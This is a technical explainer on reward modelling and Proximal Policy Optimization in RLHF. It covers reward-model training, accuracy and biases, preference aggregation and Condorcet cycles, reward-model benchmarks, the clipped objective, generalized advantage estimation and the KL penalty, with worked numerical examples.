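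Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but their training was less stable. This instability was a particular problem because the researchers also used the reward model's weights to initialize PPO's value model, a network that predicts the reward still to come.

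The larger reward model would also have required much more compute. PPO uses a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value model. With 175 billion parameters each, they would have totaled 700 billion, compared with 362 billion when the reward and value models had 6 billion each. In early experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models produced equally strong policies. Using the same reward model for every policy also made it easier to measure the effect of policy size.

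### Training on rankings

InstructGPT's largest rankings compared nine responses, which gave 36 pairs, with each response in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit after a single pass, meaning it fitted the training pairs at the expense of new ones. Each response could contribute to eight separate updates during that pass, which was much like going through the data eight times, and the reward model overfit quickly whenever it trained on the data more than once.

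The researchers solved this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element, so that they contribute to the same update. For a prompt with $K$ responses, the loss is the average over its pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_x(\theta) = -\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2} \sum_{(w,\, l)} \ln \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big).$$

Dividing by the number of pairs stops a prompt with nine responses from counting for more than a prompt with four. Processing all of a prompt's pairs together also takes less compute, because the network processes each of the nine responses once, whereas 36 separate pairs would require 72 passes. Accuracy on held-out comparisons also improved considerably.

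The 36 pairs contain much less information than 36 independent comparisons would. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, the preference for A over C follows.

Most developers have followed the rule of training for only one pass through the data. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, that a second pass can help. Eight of the 18 best reward models they trained had been trained for two passes.

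### How accurate the scores are

Researchers usually test a reward model by measuring how often it gives the higher score to the response a labeler chose. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised this accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, gaining three points from data alone would take more than 400,000 comparisons, over six times as many as the team had. Huang and colleagues' models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters reached 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% accuracy, a gain of about 2.2 points per doubling of model size.

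InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labelers seen in training with 72.4% accuracy and those of labelers left out of training with 69.6%, where guessing gives 50%. Noise in the labels limits this accuracy, and both figures are close to the rate at which two labelers agreed with each other. A reward model could in principle do better. If the labelers' mistakes were independent, that rate of agreement would mean that each labeler was right about 84% of the time, so a perfect reward model would match about 84% of their labels.

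Reward models are more accurate when people have a clear preference. On Stiennon's nine-point scale for comparing summaries, ratings of 1 and 9 mark strong preferences for one summary or the other. Huang's largest model was right 80% of the time for ratings of 1 and 77% for ratings of 9, but only 58–59% for ratings next to the middle. Huang and colleagues found the high accuracy at 1 puzzling because they took that rating to mean very low confidence. Accuracy also rose with the gap between the two scores, though the gap did not give well-calibrated probabilities.

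Overall accuracy doesn't show which features of a summary affect its score, so Stiennon and colleagues built pairs in which one summary was better by design. The table gives the share of pairs in which the better summary scored higher.

| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3B model | 6.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Same summary with people's roles swapped | 92.9% | 97.2% |
| With a small improvement by a labeler | Before the improvement | 79.4% | 82.8% |
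| Title of the post | Title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Human-written | Same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

The models did well on the first two tests. The larger model almost always detected when a summary had been edited to swap who did what to whom, which changes the meaning but hardly changes the words. When other labelers judged the small improvements without knowing which version had been edited, they chose the edited one 84.1% of the time, barely more often than the larger model did.

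The other two tests showed that the models sometimes rewarded superficial features. The larger model gave the repeated title the higher score in about 42% of cases, much more often than the smaller model did. The posts in the last test came from a forum for embarrassing stories, whose writers aren't asking for advice, yet the smaller model usually gave a higher score to the summary with the pointless question. About 62% of the posts in the dataset came from two relationship forums, where such a question often belongs in the summary, so the model had probably learned to reward it everywhere. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a reward model may likewise reward detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant, if most of the preferred responses in a dataset have these qualities.

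The best-known bias is toward length. When a labeler improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, whereas people preferred it 76.4% of the time. When the improvement made the summary longer, the model and people both preferred the edited version about 89% of the time. People also chose the longer edits more often than the shorter ones, so the model seems to have exaggerated a real preference.

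The reward model was less accurate on the summaries that matter most for PPO. When both summaries in a pair came from a policy trained with human feedback, it agreed with labelers 62% of the time, while ROUGE, a standard metric based on word overlap with a human-written summary, did no better than chance. PPO relies on the reward model's scores for such summaries, and when Stiennon and colleagues trained policies too hard to maximize those scores, the summaries got worse.

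### Preferences that a single score cannot represent

Suppose a third of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

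This is called a Condorcet cycle, and it can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that if there are no ties, some set of scores agrees with every majority if and only if there is no such cycle.

The Bradley–Terry model requires preferences to have a consistent order and their log odds to add up. If 69% of people prefer A to B (log odds of 0.8) and 62% prefer B to C (0.5), then 79% must prefer A to C (1.3). If only 60% do, the order is still consistent, but no scores fit all three percentages. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general condition that the log odds must sum to zero around every loop of comparisons.

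How often cycles occur is less clear. Liu and colleagues prove that with three or more labelers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They conclude that RLHF cannot fully capture human preferences. However, they assume that every labeler's ranking comes from one shared distribution, in which response $i$ has weight $\lambda_i$ and beats response $j$ with probability $\lambda_i / (\lambda_i + \lambda_j)$. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with scores of $\ln \lambda_i$. The population the labelers come from therefore has no cycles, and a reward model with enough data could recover its scores. The cycles in the theorem come from asking a limited number of people about many responses of similar quality.

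A cycle persists as more people are asked only if groups of them have conflicting preferences, as in the example with three groups. Liu and colleagues estimate by simulation that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses produce a cycle. They also cite evidence of cycles in real data.

Labels from language models may have this problem too. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that, in every combination of model and dataset it tested, some choices were inconsistent in ways that random noise could not explain. In a moral dilemma about whom to sacrifice, one model chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete.

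### How the fitted score settles disagreements

Disagreement can distort the scores even without a cycle. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% in the order B, C, A.

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

A majority prefers A to either B or C. But if labelers compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit scores A at 0, B at 0.31 and C at −1.24. It ranks B first and predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

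This happens because the loss is lowest when each response's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, so the response with the highest average in the last column gets the highest score. Ranking options by this average is a voting rule called the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that preference learning of this kind follows the Borda count when labelers differ in ways the data doesn't record.

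This outcome is not necessarily bad. B is a compromise that nobody ranks last, while 40% of people rank A last. The standard criticism of the Borda count is that it can favor bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*).

The result also depends on which other responses are in the data, which is harder to defend. Without C, the fit would rank A above B. Adding paraphrases of C would help B even more, and language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with close neighbors, but the developer then has to decide how to measure closeness.

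They also prove that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, a fitted reward model can rank two responses in the wrong order even if every labeler agrees on which is better. This can happen because the model scores every response with the same weights, so improving the fit on some comparisons can make it worse on others. The proof does not show how common such cases are.

Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. An even split could mean that nobody cares which response they get, or that each half of the population strongly opposes the response the other half prefers. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions, collecting two comparisons from each labeler instead of one is enough to tell these situations apart.

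The Bradley–Terry model can represent an even split between annotators by giving both responses the same score, but trained reward models often fail to do this. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models produced similar score gaps whether or not annotators agreed on a pair, even when the training data included every annotator's label. A policy trained on these scores would learn to take a side as firmly on disputed questions as on settled ones.

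One alternative is Nash learning from human feedback, which uses a network that takes two responses and predicts which one people will prefer, so it can represent cyclic preferences. The method then trains the policy in a game against other policies to win as often as possible against the strongest opponent. In the example with three groups, the solution is to give each response a third of the time.

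Liu and colleagues present this as a way to preserve minority preferences, but Nash learning does so only when no response beats all the others. Choosing between the methods is partly a choice between voting rules. In the 60–40 example, Nash learning would always give A, the response that 40% of people like least, whereas a policy trained on the Bradley–Terry scores would favor B.

Another approach keeps the score but treats it as uncertain. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of probabilistic reward models. *From Approximation to Emergence* defends the ordinary score on practical grounds. It calls the Bradley–Terry model a "local approximation" and recommends judging a reward model by its held-out accuracy, calibration and the behavior of the systems that use it.

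### Benchmarks and their limits

RewardBench, the first public benchmark for reward models, measured how often a model gave the better of two responses the higher score. Others soon followed, including RM-Bench, which *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes as a test of whether reward models can detect subtle differences and resist biases toward style.

Malik and colleagues made a harder test with 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unseen questions from real users. For most prompts, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The best in mid-2025 was an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork project, which averaged 84.1%. It scored 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

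One part of the benchmark tests the size of the gaps between scores as well as the order of the answers. A prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has several correct answers, which should all score higher than any wrong answer and have similar scores. If "red" scored far above "green", PPO would train the policy to say "red" every time.

The benchmark predicts well how a reward model will perform in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and results on other tasks was 0.87. The benchmark predicted PPO results much less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy, which averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tasks, with each of 17 reward models. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies,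 with averages of around 60. This agrees with OpenAI's experience that a 6-billion-parameter reward model was good enough for a 175-billion-parameter policy.

Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy. They had started from a different model than the policy had, although both starting models came from the Llama 3.1 family. Results were also worse when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using that reward model directly.

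Predicting the results of PPO from a reward model's ranking is even harder when the aim is to satisfy individual users. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranked reward models by how well they matched personal preferences, then compared this ranking with the quality of the policies trained against them with PPO. The rank correlation was 0.37, which was higher than the 0.14 and 0.03 of two other personalized benchmarks but still weak.

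## How does PPO update a policy?

PPO takes a batch of the policy's outputs and their rewards, and changes the weights so that the better outputs become more likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed it as a general algorithm and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). It therefore uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which the policy is in a state $s_t$ at timestep $t$ and chooses an action $a_t$. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token.

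### The policy gradient

The advantage of an action is how much better it turned out than was expected at that point. Policy gradient methods make actions with positive advantages more likely and actions with negative advantages less likely. They estimate the direction in which to move the weights as

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat A_t\big],$$

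where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over a batch of sampled timesteps and $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction that raises the probability of the chosen action fastest. A positive advantage moves the weights that way, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and a larger advantage counts for more.

The formula would still be correct on average with the total reward in place of the advantage, but the estimate would be much noisier. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and action A always earns a reward of 11 and action B a reward of 10. The network gives each action a score, and raising A's score makes A more likely. With raw rewards, each sample of A pushes A's score up by 5.5 and each sample of B pushes it down by 5. The average push is +0.25, in the right direction, but a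 small batch with more Bs than As would push the wrong way. Subtracting the average reward of 10.5 gives advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. Every sample of either action then pushes A's score up by 0.25.

Real advantages are never known this exactly, but Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) note in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that using the advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance.

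### Reusing samples, and TRPO's constraint

The policy gradient is valid only for the policy that produced the samples, so strictly, a program should take one small step on each batch of samples and then discard it. This is wasteful, because collecting a batch means running a simulator or generating whole responses. But when Schulman, Wolski and colleagues took many steps on the same batch, the policy often changed so much that it was ruined.

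Part of the reason is that the formula is the gradient of the objective $\hat A_t \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. When the advantage is −1, this objective grows without limit as the action's probability approaches zero. Repeated steps therefore keep lowering the probability, perhaps because of a single noisy sample. The damage can last because the damaged policy collects the next batch.

A partial remedy is to keep track of how far the policy has moved since it collected the data. The probability ratio compares the new policy with the old one on each sampled action:

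$$\rho_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \,\big/\, \pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t \mid s_t).$$

If the old policy chose an action 20% of the time and the new one would choose it 30%, the ratio $\rho_t(\theta)$ is 1.5, so each sample of that action should count one and a half times. The average of $\rho_t(\theta)\hat A_t$ over the batch is called a surrogate objective. It estimates how well the new policy would do, using only the existing samples.

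The surrogate corrects for the new policy's different choices of action, but not for the different states those choices lead to. For example, if a language model starts opening its responses in a new way, it must then continue from openings that the old batch doesn't contain. The surrogate is therefore accurate only near the old policy, in what researchers call a trust region.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) proved in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* that the new policy's true performance is at least the surrogate minus a constant times the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state. If the advantages are exact, maximizing this lower bound never makes the policy worse. The constant is $4\gamma A_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in absolute value and $\gamma$ is a discount that gives later rewards less weight. With a typical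 discount of 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, the constant is 39,600, which penalizes divergence so heavily that the steps would be tiny.

Their practical algorithm, TRPO, replaces the penalty with a limit on the average divergence:

$$\max_\theta\ \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\rho_t(\theta)\hat A_t\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big] \le \delta,$$

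with $\delta = 0.01$ in their experiments. Enforcing this limit takes more than ordinary gradient steps. TRPO approximates the KL divergence by a quadratic function of the weights, whose matrix has a row and a column for every weight. That matrix is too large to store, so TRPO uses the conjugate gradient method, which needs only the product of the matrix with a series of vectors. It then tries shorter and shorter steps in the resulting direction until one improves the surrogate and respects the limit.

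Each matrix product takes about as much computation as a gradient, and TRPO needs about ten per update, so a simple implementation would spend over 90% of its computation on them. Schulman, Levine and colleagues reduced this to roughly the computation of one extra gradient by using a tenth of the data for the products. However, their Atari network had only 33,500 weights, and Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, consider the method difficult to scale to language models. The reasons given in the PPO paper for replacing TRPO concern convenience, since TRPO is complicated and doesn't work with networks that use dropout (random noise during training) or share weights between the policy and the value model.

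### The clipped objective

PPO keeps the surrogate but drops the constraint. It changes the objective so that, beyond a certain point, moving the policy further earns nothing:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

The clip function returns the ratio unchanged if it is between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and otherwise returns the nearer end of that range. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. The table shows one sampled action in four situations.

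| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Minimum | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Raises the probability |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers the probability |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

A good action that is already 1.5 times as likely as before contributes 1.2 to the objective. A small change in the weights doesn't change this contribution, so its gradient is zero. The gradient is also zero for a bad action that is already half as likely as before, which contributes a constant −0.8.

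In the middle two rows, the policy has moved the wrong way, making a good action less likely or a bad one more likely. This can happen because all the samples share the same weights, so a step that helps most of them can hurt a few. The minimum selects the unclipped value in these rows, so the gradient pushes the probability back. Without the minimum, the good action would contribute a constant 0.8 and the bad one a constant −1.2, so neither would provide a gradient to correct the mistake. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried this version in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, and it failed on every robot task.

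Taking the minimum also makes the objective pessimistic, because it can never exceed the unclipped surrogate. PPO ignores changes in the ratio beyond the clipping range when they would improve the surrogate, but counts them in full when they make it worse. The PPO paper's introduction calls the objective a lower bound on the policy's performance, but strictly it is a lower bound on the surrogate, which can estimate performance poorly once the policy has moved far enough.

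### How far the policy can still move

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states that clipping in PPO "limits the surrogate's incentive, not the probability ratio or KL divergence itself". Many descriptions wrongly treat the clip range as a limit on the policy. For example, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) says that clipping limits how much the new policy may change an action's probability, and *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) says that it keeps every ratio within $\epsilon$ of 1.

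At the start of each update the new policy equals the old one, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The first step is therefore identical to a step on the unclipped surrogate, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020). The size of that step depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the objective, and a single large step can move a ratio far outside the clipping range.

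Once a ratio is outside the clipping range, that sample's gradient is zero, so its own term doesn't pull the ratio back. Other samples can push it further out, and so can momentum, the part of an optimizer's step carried over from earlier steps. On simulated robots with $\epsilon = 0.2$, Wang and colleagues found that the largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost every task, and that on three tasks more than 30% of all ratios ended up outside the range. For comparison, *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) calculates that keeping ratios between 0.5 and 2 effectively enforces a trust region.

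Keeping the sampled action's ratio in range wouldn't limit the KL divergence either. Suppose that after "The film was", the old policy gives "good" a probability of 0.5 and "fine" and "bad" 0.25 each, and that the batch contains only "good". A new policy could keep "good" at 0.5, raise "fine" to 0.5 and lower "bad" to 0. The ratio for "good" would be 1, but the KL divergence that TRPO limits would be infinite.

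The large vocabulary of a language model makes the ratio an even poorer measure of change. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a rare token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100, so clipping stops any further increase, although only about 0.001 of the total probability has moved. A common token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81, which is still inside the clipping range, although 0.19 has moved. Qi and colleagues replaced the ratio test with a direct estimate of how much the whole distribution had changed, and found training more stable and efficient.

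In practice, the average change in the policy can stay small even when individual probability ratios exceed the clip limit. Engstrom and colleagues found this in well-tuned PPO agents, whose mean KL divergence between successive policies stayed roughly within the limit used for TRPO while their largest ratios repeatedly exceeded the clip limit. Some implementations also check the KL divergence directly. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, part of its teaching materials, describes a version that takes up to 80 policy steps on each batch but stops early if the estimated KL divergence gets too large.

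### The value model and the advantage

PPO needs an advantage for every action, but the reward may not arrive until much later. A value model fills the gap by predicting the reward still to come from each state. If $r_t$ is the reward for the action at timestep $t$ and $V(s_t)$ is the prediction just before it, the simplest estimate of the advantage is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

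The one-step advantage estimate is the reward received plus the discounted value prediction for the next state, minus the prediction for the current state. It relies heavily on the value model being right. The alternative is to wait for the actual rewards and subtract only the initial prediction. That gives the correct policy gradient on average even if the value model is poor, but it credits or blames each action for everything that happened afterwards, including the results of later random choices.

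Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues analyzed and named, combines the two:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves only the first term, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the actual discounted rewards minus the initial prediction. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a program can compute the sum backward from the last timestep with the rule $\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda \hat A_{t+1}$.

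Suppose a policy writes a response of three tokens and receives a reward of 1 at the end. The value model predicted 0.5 before the first token, 0.7 before the second and 0.4 before the third. Take $\gamma = 1$, so that there is no discount, and $\lambda = 0.95$. The three values of $\delta$ are

- $0 + 0.7 - 0.5 = 0.2$ for the first token,
- $0 + 0.4 - 0.7 = -0.3$ for the second,
- $1 + 0 - 0.4 = 0.6$ for the third, since there is nothing left to predict.

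Working backward, we get an advantage of 0.6 for the third token, $-0.3 + 0.95 \times 0.6 = 0.27$ for the second, and $0.2 + 0.95 \times 0.27 = 0.46$ for the first.

| Token | Advantage, $\lambda = 0$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 0.95$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Second | −0.30 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Third | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The choice of $\lambda$ determines whether PPO makes the second token more or less likely. The prediction fell from 0.7 to 0.4 after that token, so with $\lambda = 0$ PPO makes it less likely. But the response went on to earn 1, more than the 0.7 predicted before the token, so with $\lambda = 0.95$ PPO makes it more likely. The lower setting is better if the token was a mistake that the third token repaired, but the higher one is better if the value model's lower prediction was inaccurate.

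Schulman, Moritz and colleagues consider bias from the value model's errors more dangerous than noise, because more samples reduce noise but a biased estimate can lead to a poor policy however many samples there are. This favors a $\lambda$ close to 1, and 0.95 is a common choice. They also found that the best $\gamma$ was much closer to 1 than the best $\lambda$. Lowering $\gamma$ below 1 biases the gradient even when the value model is perfect, whereas lowering $\lambda$ biases it only when the value model is wrong.

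The value model trains on the same batch as the policy, reducing the squared difference between its predictions and a target. A common target is the old prediction plus the estimated advantage. In the example, the targets would be 0.96, 0.97 and 1, so training would raise the value model's predictions for all three states. Some later algorithms don't use a value model.

### The full loop

1. **Collect a batch.** Run the current policy for a fixed number of timesteps, often in several copies at once. Record each state, action and reward, and the probability the policy gave to the action. These recorded probabilities are the denominators of the ratios.
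2. **Estimate the advantages.** Run the value model on every state, then work backward through the timesteps with GAE.
3. **Take a gradient step.** Draw a small part of the batch, a minibatch. Compute the new policy's probabilities for the recorded actions, form the ratios and take a step that raises the clipped objective. Update the value model as well. The objective may include an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its probabilities spread out so that it continues to explore.
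4. **Reuse the batch.** Repeat step 3 until every sample has been through several passes, or epochs. The recorded probabilities and the advantages stay fixed throughout.
5. **Start again.** Discard the batch and return to step 1 with the updated policy.

For the robot tasks, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues collected batches of 2,048 timesteps and trained on each batch for 10 epochs in minibatches of 64. This gave 320 gradient steps per batch, whereas the basic policy gradient method would have taken one.

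In *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024) treat steps 3 and 4 as estimating one large update, which PPO then applies in full. They multiplied this update by a tuned factor before collecting the next batch, which improved results by 5–10% over a carefully tuned version of PPO on two of three groups of tasks.

### An adaptive penalty instead of clipping

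The PPO paper also describes a version that leaves the ratio unclipped and subtracts a penalty for changing the policy:

$$L^{\text{KLPEN}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\rho_t(\theta)\hat A_t - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big].$$

TRPO avoids a penalty because no single value of $\beta$ works well on every problem, or even throughout training on one problem. PPO adjusts $\beta$ automatically. After each update, it measures the average KL divergence between the old and new policies. It doubles $\beta$ if the divergence is more than 1.5 times a chosen target, and halves $\beta$ if the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5. With a target of 0.01, a divergence of 0.02 would double $\beta$ for the next update, and one of 0.005 would halve it. Anything between about 0.007 and 0.015 would leave it unchanged.

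This penalty compares the policy with itself one update earlier, so the policy can still change a lot over many updates. The KL penalty in RLHF instead compares the policy with a fixed reference model.

### The 2017 experiments

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues first compared the objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds per task and a million timesteps of training per run. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1, then averaged them over the 21 runs.

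| Objective | Settings tried | Average scores | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | $\epsilon$ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | Target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty | $\beta$ = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Neither | | −0.39 | −0.39 |

The results strongly support limiting the update in some way. The negative score comes from one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah, on which the unrestricted policy ended up far worse than random. The evidence for choosing clipping over a penalty is weaker. The best clipped version scored 0.08 higher than the best adaptive penalty, but clipping at 0.3 scored lower than two of the three adaptive penalties, and the paper gives no error bars for these averages.

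With clipping at 0.2, PPO also beat TRPO and several other algorithms on almost all the robot tasks. Engstrom and colleagues later found that clipping was not the main reason. OpenAI's PPO code included many details that its TRPO code lacked, such as rescaling the rewards, choosing the initial weights differently and lowering the learning rate during training. Engstrom and colleagues tested each algorithm with and without these details, training at least 80 agents for each average reward in the table.

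| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extra details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| TRPO with the extra details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with the details but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO without the details | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

Adding the details improved both algorithms on every task, usually by more than switching algorithms did. PPO with the details but no clipping did better than PPO with clipping alone.

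Wang and colleagues disagree that clipping can be dropped. When they removed it or widened the range to 0.6, training failed on all their robot tasks. Learning rates may explain the difference. When Engstrom and colleagues tuned PPO without clipping, the best learning rates they found for the policy were only 13–20% of those for ordinary PPO. Small steps can apparently provide much of the same protection as clipping, but clipping lets a developer take larger steps without ruining the policy.

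The PPO paper compared PPO with A2C and ACER on 49 Atari games. A2C is a simpler policy gradient method with a value model, and ACER is a more complicated one that also learns from stored experience. The table shows how many games each algorithm won, based on averages over three runs.

| Measure | PPO | ACER | A2C | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward over all of training | 30 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
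| Average reward over the last 100 episodes | 19 | 28 | 1 | 1 |

The first measure favors algorithms that learn quickly, and the second favors algorithms that end with a better policy. PPO usually learned faster, but ACER finished ahead in more games. OpenAI still made PPO its default reinforcement learning algorithm, citing its ease of use and performance.

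## How is PPO applied to a language model?

In the robot and Atari experiments, a simulator responded to each action with a new state and often a reward. A language model produces text, and the reward model scores it once, when it is finished. To apply PPO to language models, OpenAI's researchers treated each token as an action and added a KL penalty to the reward. For InstructGPT, they also mixed pretraining gradients into the PPO updates.

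### Tokens as actions

| | Atari game | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | The picture on the screen | The prompt and the tokens written so far |
| Action | A move of the joystick | The next token |
| Episode | One game | One response |
| Reward | Points during the game | The reward model's score after the last token |

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) sets out this mapping formally. Unlike in most reinforcement learning problems, the next state is deterministic. It is always the old text with the chosen token added, so all the randomness comes from the policy's sampling. The episode ends when the policy produces an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit, which was 48 tokens for the summaries and about 1,000 for InstructGPT.

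Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT's training task as a bandit problem, in which a single decision is followed by a reward. The training program presents a random customer prompt, takes a complete response, returns a reward and ends the episode. The whole response is then one action, which seems to conflict with treating it as hundreds of actions.

The two descriptions set the same goal as long as the discount $\gamma$ is 1, as Brown, Wells and colleagues explain in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025). The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Any penalty based on that logarithm can therefore be applied token by token, and the total reward will equal the single reward in the bandit version. A discount below 1 would break this equality. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a score at the end of a 500-token response would be discounted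 to less than 1% of its value at the first token. Neither OpenAI project used a discount.

To assign credit, PPO computes a probability ratio and an advantage for every token, so it can make one token in a response more likely and another less likely. Some later algorithms instead treat the whole response as a single action, as in a bandit problem.

### The reward and its KL penalty

Stiennon and colleagues define the full reward for a response as

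$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to those the reward model has seen. It also works as an entropy bonus, because the reward falls as the policy becomes more certain of its own responses.

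Suppose a response scores 1.5 and its log-probability ratio is 10. The policy is then $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely to write this response as the reference model is. In a response of 50 tokens, raising each token's probability by about 22% is enough to produce this ratio. With InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02, the penalty is 0.2 and the reward is 1.3. With the summarization project's coefficient of 0.05, the penalty is 0.5 and the reward is 1.0.

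The average log ratio over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, which is never negative. The log ratio for a single response can be negative, and the penalty then becomes a small bonus.

The training program charges each token for its own log ratio and adds the reward model's score at the last token. If the response above had four tokens, the rewards might look like this:

| Token | Log ratio | Reward, $\beta = 0.02$ | Reward, $\beta = 0.05$ |
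|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| Second | −1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Third | 3 | −0.06 | −0.15 |
| End of text | 2 | 1.5 − 0.04 = 1.46 | 1.5 − 0.10 = 1.40 |
| Total | 10 | 1.30 | 1.00 |

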